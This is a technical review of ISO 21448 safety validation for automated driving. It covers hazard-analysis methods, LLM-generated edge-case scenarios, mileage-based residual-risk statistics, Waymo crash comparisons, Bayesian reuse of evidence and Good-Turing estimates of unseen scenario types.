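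Guideword analysis uses short prompts to make engineers consider each way a step could go wrong. The 2019 specification applies it to misuse. The analyst combines each guideword for human error, such as "do not understand", "false recognition" or "unable", with a point of contact between driver and car. For example, if the car can no longer detect the lane boundary, it warns the driver to take over. Combining "do not understand" with "warning" produces a scenario in which the driver does not know what the warning means, so the car leaves its lane.

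A cause tree, or fault tree, starts with a hazard and branches down into the combinations of causes that could produce it. For needless braking, one branch might be a false echo and another a misread road sign. The tree includes only causes that someone has thought of. Adee's Bayesian network model of missed vehicles adds probabilities to a similar structure.

Analysts using system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) start by listing the commands that each controller, human or machine, can give, such as "change lane". For each command, they identify circumstances in which giving, withholding or mistiming it would be dangerous, and then why the controller might do so. For example, the controller can have wrong information about the neighbouring lane even though every component is working. Because STPA covers such cases, it is suitable for functional insufficiencies as well as faults.

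Engineers also use records of real crashes and have recently begun using language models to propose test scenarios. The next two studies show what each can add.

### A worked analysis of a motorway system

Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020), in *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, applied the 2019 specification to a generic motorway system for the US government. The system is at Level 3 of driving automation: it steers, brakes and watches the road itself, but a human must be ready to take over on request. The analysis covers only keeping to a lane and changing lanes, and it found four hazards:

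- The vehicle leaves its lane or the road.
- It changes lane into a space that is occupied or obstructed.
- It stops partway through a lane change.
- It interferes with a more important safety system.

From these four hazards, Becker and colleagues derived 59 possible triggering events (the older term for triggering conditions) related to sensors, algorithms and other system limits, and 22 related to misuse. They also proposed 126 measures against these events.

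In one case, an automated car uses a camera to find the lane markings. Where the markings are missing, a common strategy is to follow the vehicle in front until they reappear or the driver takes over. To find conditions that could defeat this strategy, the analysts went through the variables in the US database of fatal crashes, which include drivers swerving or failing to stay in their lane. If the vehicle in front swerves, the automated car can follow it out of the lane, which is the first hazard on the list. To counter this, the analysts suggest checking the leading vehicle's path against surrounding landmarks. The software in this example has a category for the leading vehicle and may track it perfectly, but it has no category for a leading vehicle that is unsafe to follow.

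The same database includes crosswinds, which a camera cannot detect. The suggested measure is to compare the path the software planned with the path the car takes. Unlike the landmark check, this comparison could also reveal a sideways drift whose cause nobody had listed.

The exercise was done on paper, without simulation or testing, so the 81 triggering events are candidates whose frequency and effect on a real car have not been measured. Experts interviewed by Becker and colleagues agreed that developers will probably never identify all unknown hazardous scenarios.

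### Edge cases from AI agents

In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (October 2026), Hodge, Paterson and Alexander automated part of the search with two language models running on a laptop. They tested a simulated robot in a round room, where it had to visit numbered tiles in order without hitting obstacles. The robot had learned to navigate by trial and error over 15 million randomly generated scenarios.

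One language model proposed layouts of tiles and obstacles, and the other criticised them so the first could revise them. The simulator then ran the robot through each layout 50 times. If the robot succeeded in 45 runs or fewer, hit obstacles more than 24 times, or reached less than three-quarters of the tiles on average, the program requested similar layouts. Otherwise it requested layouts that differed from recent ones.

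Hodge and colleagues compared 512 of these layouts with 512 from each of two random generators. The robot completed 82.0% of its runs in layouts from one random generator and 79.6% in those from the other, which always placed at least five obstacles. It succeeded less often in the agents' layouts and collided more. The lowest-scoring layout had a dense cluster of obstacles near the starting point. In 50 runs there, the robot hit obstacles 89 times, ran out of time 15 times and went to a wrong tile seven times.

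Crowding alone might explain part of the difference between the agents and the random generators. The agents usually chose the permitted maximum of ten obstacles and 20 tiles, and sometimes exceeded the obstacle limit, whereas the random generators varied both numbers. A random generator fixed at ten obstacles and 20 tiles would have tested this explanation. Without that test, the comparison does not establish that the agents placed obstacles more cleverly. The agents also covered less of the room than the random generators, so Hodge and colleagues recommend their method as a supplement to random testing.

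### A lidar target in rain and at a distance

Clause 7 requires engineers to identify triggering conditions and judge how the system responds to them. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (October 2026), Patel and Jung examined how much evidence that judgement requires.

Patel and Jung studied lidar detectors that draw boxes around cars. Each box has an uncertainty score, and engineers can reduce false detections by discarding boxes whose score is above a cut-off. The strictest target they could test required that at most 1% of the boxes kept be wrong, averaged over frames (single lidar snapshots). They chose a cut-off on data from one condition and applied it unchanged in another. They tested transfers between near and far distances, between clear weather and rain, and between two public datasets. Each dataset had its own detector, made of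 four neural networks. For each transfer, a statistical test showed that the target was met, that it was missed, or that the result was inconclusive.

Treating every frame as independent evidence gave a definite answer in 168 of 240 tests. At the 1% limit, the only consistent failure came when one type of cut-off was moved from the detector trained on the nuScenes dataset to the one trained on KITTI. Cut-offs moved to rain or long distances failed consistently only at a looser limit of 10%. In one rain example, the average share of wrong boxes rose from 9% to 17%.

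Where the detector still met the 1% target after a transfer, it did so with a cut-off that kept at most 29% of the correct boxes. The software that plans the route therefore never received most of the cars the detector had found. A missed car can be more dangerous than a false one, so Patel and Jung want a second target for missed objects.

Even these results overstate the evidence, because consecutive frames in nuScenes are half a second apart and show nearly the same scene. When Patel and Jung counted each continuous recording as one piece of evidence, only five of the 240 tests gave a definite answer, all of them favourable and all at the 10% limit. Showing that the 1% target holds in a single condition would take at least 368 independent recordings with no wrong detections among the boxes kept. The part of nuScenes they used has 150 recordings, 24 of which show rain in daylight.

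The study does not isolate the effect of rain, because the rainy recordings also differed from the dry ones in location and traffic. It also used only two public datasets, and a manufacturer will have more data. It does show that experts can identify a condition without having enough evidence to assess it. Every expert lists rain, but the data were insufficient to determine whether the detector meets its target in rain.

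### AI components and the next edition

According to Patel and Jung, ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, requires developers to identify when an AI component meets its safety requirements for only some of its possible inputs, and to report this to the team that builds the larger system. That team can then restrict the operational design domain or add a safeguard elsewhere. The specification also does not consider training and test data independent if they share nearly identical frames.

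ISO 21448 deals with how the vehicle behaves, and ISO/PAS 8800 adds a safety process for the data and models inside it. In 2019, ISO covered this subject only in a short annex, where it recommended checking a trained network against separately collected data. Hodge and colleagues read ISO/PAS 8800 as requiring artificial edge cases to test for gaps in the data and the model. They also note that it sets objectives but doesn't prescribe how to meet them, which leaves developers as much freedom as ISO 21448 does.

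ISO 21448 is under revision. ISO's French project page, *Véhicules routiers — Sécurité de la fonction attendue*, lists a second edition that will replace the 2022 standard. A later register entry for ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* shows the project at the early working-draft stage on 3 July 2026, with the same scope as in 2022.

### New combinations and new factors

The methods above start from a list of conditions, so they tend to produce new combinations of those conditions far more easily than new conditions. They may therefore miss hazards for which the system has no category.

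The 2019 specification lists 76 factors in eight categories, such as weather, road shape and roadside objects, and ISO states that the list is not comprehensive. Taking one factor from each category gives about 22 million combinations, but working through all of them would not identify a factor missing from the list. One entry, "peculiar vehicle", is a catch-all as uninformative as the "unknown" state in Gansch and Adee's network.

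The language models were more limited. Their scenario format had fields only for obstacles and tiles, so they could arrange these in many ways but could not propose a wet floor or a person walking through the room. Hodge and colleagues note that the format could also describe weather or moving objects, but somebody would first have to decide to include them.

Crash records widen the search but do not remove the limit. Becker and colleagues assembled 210 variables, and the crash database contributed conditions missing from the 2019 list, such as swaying trailers. The people who code crashes already knew about these conditions, because they create a code for a behaviour only when it is common enough to need one. The database also reflects decades of human driving, so it may contain no trace of a hazard peculiar to automated cars, such as braking for the radar echo of a drinks can.

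Such analyses can find new factors. Adee's statistical test, for example, added traffic density to the experts' model. STPA also depends less on a list of road conditions, because analysts start from a dangerous command and may propose any reason for it. However, a statistical test needs a record of the relevant factor, and an STPA workshop needs someone who can imagine the reason.

More seriously, none of these methods shows how much remains undiscovered. The 81 triggering events in the motorway analysis might be most of the total or a small part of it. A search that keeps turning up the same conditions may be nearly complete, or the team may have exhausted its list while other conditions remain outside it. Hodge and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has no absolute measure of coverage.

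### The separate evaluation of unknown scenarios

The 2022 standard evaluates the residual risk from unknown scenarios in a separate clause from the risk from known scenarios, rather than relying on clause 7 to determine how much risk remains. The 2019 text explains the difference through the pass criteria. An analysis that works through a list of known triggering conditions must cover every item, while a search for unlisted conditions must provide statistical confidence that they pose no unreasonable risk.

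The methods for this second task include long test drives, fleet tests and randomised inputs. ISO wants the operating conditions to be random enough to expose unknown hazardous scenarios. The main advantage over the methods of clause 7 is that a real road can include a factor no engineer listed. A test driver can notice that the car braked needlessly for a strange object without having a category for that object. However, developers must define unintended behaviour beforehand, and harm outside that definition can go unrecorded.

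In practice, the search for unknown scenarios is not fully separate from the engineers' lists. The methods that ISO suggested for it in 2019 include simulations of selected scenarios and test cases based on "error guessing", both of which begin with what engineers already suspect. In ISO's example of a lane-keeping system, the developers make a long drive to look for unknown scenarios, find no new hazardous ones and accept the residual risk, but they choose what to drive from a catalogue based on existing knowledge. If the catalogue omits a type of road, the drive provides no evidence about it. For the types it includes, the strength of the evidence depends on how far the car has driven.

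## Residual risk from unknown scenarios: how much testing would show it is acceptable

A long drive can measure the risk from hazards that no catalogue lists, because every injury counts, whatever its cause. Engineers count the harmful outcomes over enough representative operation and compare their rate with the highest rate they would accept. The total includes harm from both common and rare hazards. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* calls a limit on this total "global" to distinguish it from limits that engineers check one scenario at a time.

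The argument needs two numbers. The acceptance criterion is the level of residual risk below which a system counts as acceptably safe. The validation target is the pass mark for a test that a company uses to argue that its system meets the criterion, such as a distance driven without a hazardous event.

### Choosing an acceptance criterion

ISO 21448 does not insist on a numerical criterion. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, point out that a company can follow its binding clauses while judging every risk in words. The standard does suggest four principles for choosing a criterion, which Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, trace through to a test distance:

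- *Globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB, "globally at least as good"): the new system must be at least as safe overall as comparable systems already in use.
- Positive risk balance: the system must prevent more harm than it causes. For automated cars, this usually means less harm than human drivers cause.
- As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP): the company keeps reducing the risk until further measures would cost far more than they are worth.
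- Minimal endogenous mortality (MEM): the added risk of death must be small beside the lowest natural death rate of any age group.

A comparison with human drivers depends on which drivers are included. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, report that UN Regulation 157 and the EU's rules for driverless cars define a risk as unreasonable if it exceeds that of "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". Average crash rates also include drunk and distracted drivers. The legal standard is stricter but harder to quantify, because calculating a crash rate for careful drivers would require knowing how far people drive while sober and attentive, and nobody publishes that mileage.

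ISO gives an example for automatic emergency braking, which sometimes brakes for no reason. Dividing the total distance people drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions gives the average distance between collisions. The system may brake needlessly no more often than these collisions occur, with an optional safety factor. Betschinske and colleagues observe that this limit is strict because most needless braking causes no collision, but also generous because it assumes the system prevents every rear-end collision, which it cannot do.

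### From an acceptable rate to a distance

Suppose harmful events occur independently of one another, at a constant average rate of r per kilometre. Under the Poisson model, the standard description of such events, the probability of seeing none in d kilometres is e^(−rd). The company wants a system that only just reaches the acceptable rate A to pass by luck with a probability of at most α. That requires e^(−Ad) ≤ α, so the shortest sufficient distance is

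d = −ln(α) / A.

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is about 3. If the acceptable rate is one event per 100 million km, the car must drive about 300 million km without a single event.

The 95% means that a system exactly at the limit would fail the test 95% of the time, and a worse system would fail more often. It does not mean that a system that passes has a 95% probability of being acceptable. Systems safer than the limit often fail too. One that is twice as safe as the limit passes only 22% of the time, and one that is ten times as safe passes 74% of the time.

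ISO prescribes no confidence level. According to Betschinske and colleagues, its example uses 67%, which would cut the distance here to 111 million km, while 99% would raise it to 461 million. A company can also allow for bad luck by permitting one event in 474 million km or two in 630 million, but it has to choose before the test starts. If it plans for no events but extends the drive to 474 million km after having one, a system at the limit passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, because it has two chances to pass.

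### Counting dangerous behaviour instead of harm

Few test fleets can drive 300 million km, so an annex to ISO 21448 suggests counting an earlier and more frequent event. Most hazardous behaviour hurts nobody, and the annex splits the accepted rate of harm accordingly:

A = R × P(exposure) × P(no control) × P(severity).

R is the rate of the hazardous behaviour. The other factors are the probabilities that the behaviour happens where it can hurt someone, that nobody then avoids the harm, and that the harm is severe enough to count.

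Needless hard braking is an example, using invented figures. Another car is close behind in 20% of cases, its driver fails to stop in time in 25% of those, and 20% of the resulting collisions cause an injury that counts, so 1% of needless brakings cause such an injury. The company can then accept one needless braking per million kilometres, and the validation target falls from 300 million km to 3 million km.

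Putze and colleagues find three mistakes in this step. Each factor should depend on everything earlier in the chain, not just on the factor before it. Several behaviours can cause the same injury and have to share the allowance. For example, a car behind a truck that sheds plates of ice might follow too closely or swerve badly, and either could injure its passengers. The factors also depend on the system itself, since a car that drives itself only in traffic jams nearly always has another vehicle nearby. Putze and colleagues replace the formula with a sum over all known combinations of triggering condition T, hazardous behaviour B and hazardous event E:

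P(harm) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B|T) × P(E|B,T) × P(harm|E,B,T).

They state that this bound assumes harm arises only from combinations that somebody has identified. The shortcut therefore depends on a list of identified combinations, and counting outcomes was meant to avoid the need for one.

The error can be large. For example, headlights close behind the car might sometimes cause a reflection that makes it brake, without anyone knowing. Another car would then be behind every time this happened, instead of 20% of the time, so the combined factor would be 0.05 and the accepted rate of braking would cause five times the accepted harm. An unlisted behaviour that occurs once in 10 million km and injures someone half the time would also exceed the limit fivefold. A 3-million-km test has a 74% chance of never encountering it. A 300-million-km test would produce about 15 injuries, so the car would almost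 certainly fail.

A defender of the split can reply that a car has only a few kinds of movement, even if their causes are endless. Becker and colleagues needed only four hazards to cover the 81 triggering events in their motorway analysis, so engineers could estimate the factors for each kind of movement, whatever its cause. This works fairly well for severity, which depends mostly on speed and what the car hits, but less well for exposure and control, because the reason the car braked can also determine who is behind it. Without evidence about unknown causes, the cautious choice is to set their combined factor to 1. Then 3 million km without dangerous behaviour supports an upper limit of one harmful event per million kilometres, a hundred times the acceptable rate.

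### The record of driverless fleets by 2026

Early calculations suggested that test driving alone was not a practical way to show that a self-driving car is safe enough. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) describe the best known of these, by the RAND Corporation, in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no more deadly. Werling and colleagues use the term "approval trap" for the situation of a company that builds a car first and then needs a large fleet and many years to prove it safe by mileage alone.

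Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At the rate of more than 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported that month, a fleet covers 300 million km in about 47 weeks. The company compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
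|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Under the Poisson model, three events in that distance put the true rate below 0.029 per million miles, about a seventh of the human rate, with 95% confidence. That upper bound equals 1.8 events per 100 million km, so the record would not meet the stricter limit of one used above. Waymo does not report deaths separately and considers its mileage still too small for a statistically significant comparison.

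An independent analysis supports the direction of these results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, examined crashes from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco. IIHS could not calculate crash rates for other companies because US rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo volunteers its mileage.

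This evidence became available after the cars were carrying passengers. Waymo bases each release on a safety case and uses this evidence to check earlier safety decisions. A manufacturer with no fleet on the road still faces the approval trap.

### Five premises

The Poisson model assumes a constant rate, although a wet night is more dangerous than a dry morning. This variation does not matter while the mix of conditions stays the same, because the test measures the average over that mix. A change in the mix is more serious. Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles*, mention changes such as e-scooters, faster bicycles and pandemic face masks, and add that automated cars will change how other people behave in traffic. Continued counting after release can reveal a rising rate, but only after people have been hurt.

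The calculation also assumes that harmful events are independent, which is false if a new road sign misleads a whole fleet on the same day. If harmful events always came in groups of five, a system at the acceptable rate would pass the 300-million-km test 55% of the time instead of 5%, because there would be longer stretches without any events. Engineers can count each group once and adjust the limit, much as Patel and Jung counted whole lidar recordings instead of frames, but they have to know what links the events. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, take a more general approach. They add a second unknown, the probability that one failure directly follows another, and ask assessors how confident they are that the tests are related.

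Test conditions have to resemble the conditions of use. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets but not freeways, and none of its cities gets much snow. Using the operational design domain to limit the claim to tested conditions works for named conditions such as snow. But Marko and colleagues argue that any division of the world into relevant and irrelevant conditions will leave something out, since anything physically possible can happen on a road. Representative driving also encounters unnamed conditions in roughly their natural proportions, but nobody can check the proportion of a condition that has no name.

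Software seldom stays unchanged for 300 million km. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases, arguing that dividing them would leave too little data and that recent miles dominate the total. If one release drove for six weeks at the present pace without an event, its record would support an upper limit of only about one event per 13 million km. The pooled record is better evidence that Waymo's process for approving releases has produced safe software so far than that any one release is safe. That evidence is useful, but the average could mask one bad update, and Marko and colleagues warn that a repair can disrupt functions that had already been proven.

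The last premise, that somebody notices and counts the harm, matters most for missing categories. US drivers leave about a third of injury crashes unreported, but robotaxi companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage until the rules changed in 2025. IIHS judged only 22% of 736 reported crashes serious enough for an ordinary driver to call the police. This difference in reporting makes robotaxis look worse, and analysts can correct for it.

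Other gaps have the opposite effect. To match police data, Waymo counts only crashes in which something touches its vehicle. If a robotaxi's odd manoeuvre makes a cyclist swerve into a van, the injury is not counted. Nor is the delay to an ambulance stuck behind a stalled robotaxi, because nobody has crashed. Counting more outcomes helps, but somebody must first think of them, so the method still requires a list of harms even though it does not require a list of causes.

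Failure records can also lack detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that either allows a planned movement or intervenes. In their example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two missed dangers. A coarse log would record four failures without distinguishing between the two kinds. They find that even deliberately cautious calculations from such logs can be dangerously optimistic. Detailed logging is also difficult, because when the monitor brakes and nothing happens, engineers have to simulate what would have happened without the braking.

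### Ten ways to drive less

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to shorten the required drive, using automatic emergency braking as their test case.

| Approach | How it saves driving | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the acceptance criterion | Counts hazardous behaviour instead of harm | Factors may depend on the system or on each other |
| Splitting the hazardous behaviour | Measures frequent precursors separately | Older data may not fit the new system |
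| Redundancy | Tests independent channels separately | Channels may share a weakness |
| Lower certainty | Accepts a weaker test | Needs a justification that nobody has offered |
| Sequential testing | Checks the result as data arrive | Rarely shortens the minimum distance |
| Bayesian statistics | Adds earlier knowledge | No standard way to express that knowledge |
| High-yield routes | Seeks out difficult roads | No proven correction for the biased sample |
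| Extreme value analysis | Extrapolates from near misses | Depends on how engineers measure a near miss |
| Virtual road tests | Replays old recordings | New sensors would have recorded something else |
| Scenario-based testing | Tests selected situations | No agreed measure of sufficient coverage |

They acknowledge that their ratings are subjective, but firmly conclude that none of the ten can fully replace road testing. Even if scenario-based testing matures, engineers will need road data to check how well their scenarios cover real driving conditions.

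Redundancy could bring one of the largest reductions in testing. In the three-sensor example by Werling and colleagues, it reduces the number of pedestrian encounters needed by a factor of about 100, unless an unlisted cause makes the sensors fail at the same time.

Extreme value analysis needs no list of causes, so it may be better suited to unknown hazards. Analysts record how close each encounter came to a collision, then extrapolate to estimate how often collisions would happen. Studies in the review needed much less driving to obtain results consistent with crash statistics. The method works if collisions are extreme cases of events that are common in milder forms. It would miss a hazard that causes no near misses first, such as an object the car never detects and hits at full speed on the first encounter.

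Sequential testing suits a company that expects a few events and does not want to start again after each one. At 99% confidence, however, the test can shorten the minimum distance only if it has a more than 92% chance of rejecting a system that meets its stricter target. Practice is less demanding than any of these calculations. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft ISO specification under which Level 3 systems need about as much test driving as current Level 2 systems, although the formula would require far more.

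### Conservative Bayesian inference

The main alternative to the plain count combines it with what engineers already believe about the design. Ordinary Bayesian statistics requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the test. When the test produces few or no failures, arbitrary details of that distribution can decide the result. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement of belief, such as "we are 90% confident that the rate is below this goal", and gives the least favourable result among all prior distributions compatible with that statement.

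For a drive of n miles without a death, Zhao and colleagues' result is, to a close approximation,

confidence = θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)).

Here ε is the engineering goal, θ is the prior confidence that the car meets it, and p is the limit the company wants to demonstrate. Zhao and colleagues set p at the human death rate from the RAND study and ε a hundred times lower. The distance needed for 95% confidence then depends heavily on θ:

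| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Death-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

The values for 10% and 90% are theirs, and the other two follow from the formula. A company that believes there is a 50% chance it has met its goal needs almost as many test miles as RAND's 275 million. One that is already 95% confident needs no testing, so any reduction in testing comes from the strength of the prior belief.

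A single death greatly increases the testing required. With 90% prior confidence that the car meets its safety goal, 186 million miles without a death would support a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles. After one death, supporting the same limit takes 3.9 billion miles. The increase is so large because the method makes the least favourable assumption about how the car could have met its goal. After a death, that assumption is that a car meeting the goal would almost never kill anyone, so the death counts heavily as evidence that the car is worse than the limit.

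The method can also carry evidence over to a new city or software version, whereas simply counting miles would mean ignoring the change or starting again. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death. If the company is certain that a second city is no more dangerous, it needs no further miles there. If it is 99% confident, it needs 19 million, and if it is 80% confident, it needs 170 million, more than in the first city. The calculation assumes that the company's only belief about safety in the second city is that it is no worse than in the first. Beyond a certain point, additional miles in the first city increase the number needed in the second, because they support the possibility that the car is excellent in the first city and inadequate in the second.

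*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) adds a direct belief about how the new conditions compare with the old. In its example, a car moves from winter to summer driving, where difficult scenarios fall from 14% to 9%. If assessors are 90% confident that summer is no worse, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. The calculation depends on having a reason to think the new conditions are no worse, and a company rarely has one when it moves from summer to winter.

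Salako and Muhammad also describe work by Bishop and colleagues that applies the method to staged deployment. A company starts with a small fleet, limits how far it drives, and expands as safe operation strengthens the prediction for the next stage. This offers a way out of the approval trap, although the first passengers and pedestrians are still part of the test.

The method accounts for unknown hazards through θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on verification, simulation, simple backup systems and the record of similar designs. Verification and simulation mostly address hazards that engineers have listed. Suppose they make a team 90% confident that the listed hazards meet the goal, but the team thinks there is a one-in-three chance that unlisted hazards push the total risk above it. Overall confidence, θ, then falls to 60%, and the death-free distance required rises from 69 million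 to 235 million miles. The one-in-three figure is a catch-all probability, so it needs a basis such as a record of past surprises.

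## Unseen mass: estimating how often something new will turn up

Suppose engineers assign every trip in a fleet's driving log to one type of situation and count how often each type occurs. They can then use the number of types that occurred only once to estimate the unseen mass, which is the total probability of all the types not yet in the log. The unseen mass equals the chance that the next trip will be of a new type.

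### The Good-Turing estimate

I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed the standard method while trying to break the German Enigma cipher, as Painsky (2022) recounts in *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*. If f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once in n trips, then

unseen mass ≈ f₁ / n.

For example, if 40 types each appear exactly once in 50,000 trips, the estimate is 40/50,000 = 0.0008, so about one trip in 1,250 will bring a new type. This estimate doesn't require specifying what the new type might be or how many types exist.

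This works because the order of trips doesn't matter if they are independent and road conditions stay the same. The next trip then has almost the same chance of being new as a trip picked at random from the log has of being a type that occurs nowhere else in it, which is true of 40 of the 50,000 trips. The chances differ slightly because the next trip has 50,000 others to match instead of 49,999. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) cites a proof that this shifts the estimate by at most 1/n on average, here a fortieth of its value.

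Chance adds a larger error. When few types have been seen exactly once, the formula of Rajaraman and colleagues gives a typical error of about √(f₁ + 2f₂) / n, where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of types seen once and twice. With 20 types seen twice, the error is about 0.00018, which puts the true figure roughly between one trip in 1,600 and one in 1,000.

Guarantees that hold for every possible distribution are much weaker. In the worst case, the typical error for 50,000 trips is 0.0035, over four times the estimate. An older bound, which holds with 95% confidence, allows an error of 39 percentage points. The worst case resembles a world of about 59,000 equally common types, where more than 40% of trips would be singletons. A log with only 40 singletons is very different from that, so the smaller error is more realistic.

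The estimate still assumes independent trips, which fails when a whole fleet meets the same oddity at once. *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) gives the example of Halloween costumes. If 30 cars encounter costumed pedestrians on one evening, the log records that type 30 times. It should count as a singleton, and leaving it out of the singleton count makes the estimate too low.

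Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied the method to fuzzing, a form of software testing. A program called a fuzzer runs other software on huge numbers of generated inputs to expose security flaws. If a week of fuzzing has exposed no flaw, any flaw would be a new type of behaviour, so the chance that the next input exposes one can't exceed the unseen mass. Calculating this limit doesn't require a list of possible flaws. Böhme tested the estimates on six programs, with 8.2 months of fuzzing in total. They were reasonably accurate and improved with more inputs, even though the fuzzer selected inputs partly on the basis of earlier results. The limit covers only the kinds of input the fuzzer generates, and an attacker may choose others. A fleet's estimate is likewise limited to the roads and seasons in which it has driven.

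### How many samples it takes to see a category

If a category occurs in a fraction p of all trips, it takes about 3/p independent trips to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For a category that occurs once in 10,000 trips, that is about 30,000 trips. The arithmetic is the same as for the event-free distance.

The rule also gives an upper limit on how common a missing category is. If engineers chose a category in advance and never saw it in 50,000 trips, it probably occurs less than once in 16,700 trips. Painsky's method gives a limit of about one in 4,400 that holds for all the missing categories at once, but it limits how often each one occurs, not their total. A thousand missing categories could each occur once in a million trips, well within the limit, and together they would produce something new every thousand trips on average.

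Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, used this reasoning to decide when a company can stop collecting driving data. They treated the question as a coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets of stickers someone must buy to complete an album. They added a hypothetical scenario type with a chosen frequency to the known types, then simulated random draws until every type had appeared. With 15 known types and a hypothetical type that made up one in 1,000 draws on average, 95% of the simulated collections were complete within 2,991 draws. When the frequency was one in 10,000, reaching 95% took 29,966 draws.

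Both figures are close to 3/p, because the hypothetical type was much rarer than the known ones. In another example, with 30 known types, the rarest turned up about once in 10,000 draws. Completing that collection took 46,007 draws even when the hypothetical type was ten times as common.

### Highway scenarios in 64, 128 or 253 categories

Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, applied the method to highD, a public dataset of German motorway traffic filmed by drones. They took 9,841 three-second scenarios, each with up to nine vehicles, and trained a neural network to group them by the vehicles' positions and speeds. They repeated this with limits of 64, 128 and 256 categories. The network used every category in the first two sets and all but three in the largest. The table shows how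 many scenarios a dataset would need to have 95% confidence of containing every known category and one hypothetical new one.

| Known categories | New category at 1 in 1,000 | At 1 in 10,000 | At 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

In the last column the new category is the rarest, so the results are close to 3/p. In the first column, the requirement rises almost eightfold between 64 and 128 categories, probably because a category that contains just one of the 9,841 scenarios would need about 29,500 samples on its own. The 9,841 scenarios are enough for the first entry in the table but far too few for the one below it, even though the traffic is the same.

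Roßberg and colleagues call their results approximate because they capped the simulations at 100,000, when their accuracy target would have required trillions. A more serious limitation is that they balanced the data so that keeping to the lane, moving left and moving right each made up about a third. This helps to train the network, but drivers on a real motorway mostly keep to their lane. The category frequencies, and the sample sizes based on them, therefore apply to the balanced dataset rather than to real motorway driving.

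### Blind-spot mass

A system can also struggle with situations that its data contain but only rarely. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend unseen mass to cover these. Blind-spot mass is the total probability of all states that appear fewer than τ times in the data:

Bₙ(τ) = Σ P(x), summed over every state x with Nₙ(x) < τ.

P(x) is the true probability of state x, and Nₙ(x) is its count in n observations. With τ = 1, blind-spot mass equals unseen mass. With τ = 5, it also includes states seen one to four times.

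Pal and colleagues tested the idea on wearable sensors that recognise activities such as walking. They took recordings of two people from a public dataset, PAMAP2, and cut them into 1,533 five-second windows. Describing each window by activity alone gave 14 states. Adding sensor tilt raised the number to 44, and adding movement intensity raised it to 78. Blind-spot mass grew with each refinement, because the same windows were spread over more states. The effective sample is smaller than 1,533 windows, since each window shares half its data with the next and all come from two people.

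The paper's main result, a blind-spot mass of about 95% at τ = 5, comes from two other datasets: a company's 1,674 sensor windows, divided even more finely, and 275 hospital admissions, grouped by main diagnosis. Both gave 94.9%, which Pal and colleagues take as evidence that poor coverage is a general property of machine learning in use. The agreement is weak evidence for this, because the result depends on how finely they divided each dataset. In PAMAP2, for example, even the rarest of the 14 activities filled at least 15 windows, so the same calculation for activities alone gives zero.

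Pal and colleagues describe their calculation as a Good-Turing estimate, but they used plug-in probabilities for their results, taking each state's share of the sample as its true probability. A state that never appeared therefore has a probability of zero and adds nothing to the 95%, which covers only states that were seen rarely. In the hospital data, the figure means that about 261 of the 275 admissions had a diagnosis that occurred one to four times in the sample, not that 95% of future patients will have a diagnosis missing from the data.

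Good-Turing estimation can correct this. It estimates the total probability of states seen exactly r times as (r + 1)fᵣ₊₁ / n, where fᵣ₊₁ is the number of states seen r + 1 times. Summing this for r = 0 to 4 gives the share of observations in states seen one to five times, which is at least as large as the plug-in figure, so the 95% may be slightly too low as an estimate of blind-spot mass. The r = 0 term, f₁ / n, is the share of observations in states seen only once. It estimates the probability of states never seen, which a plug-in calculation always sets to zero.

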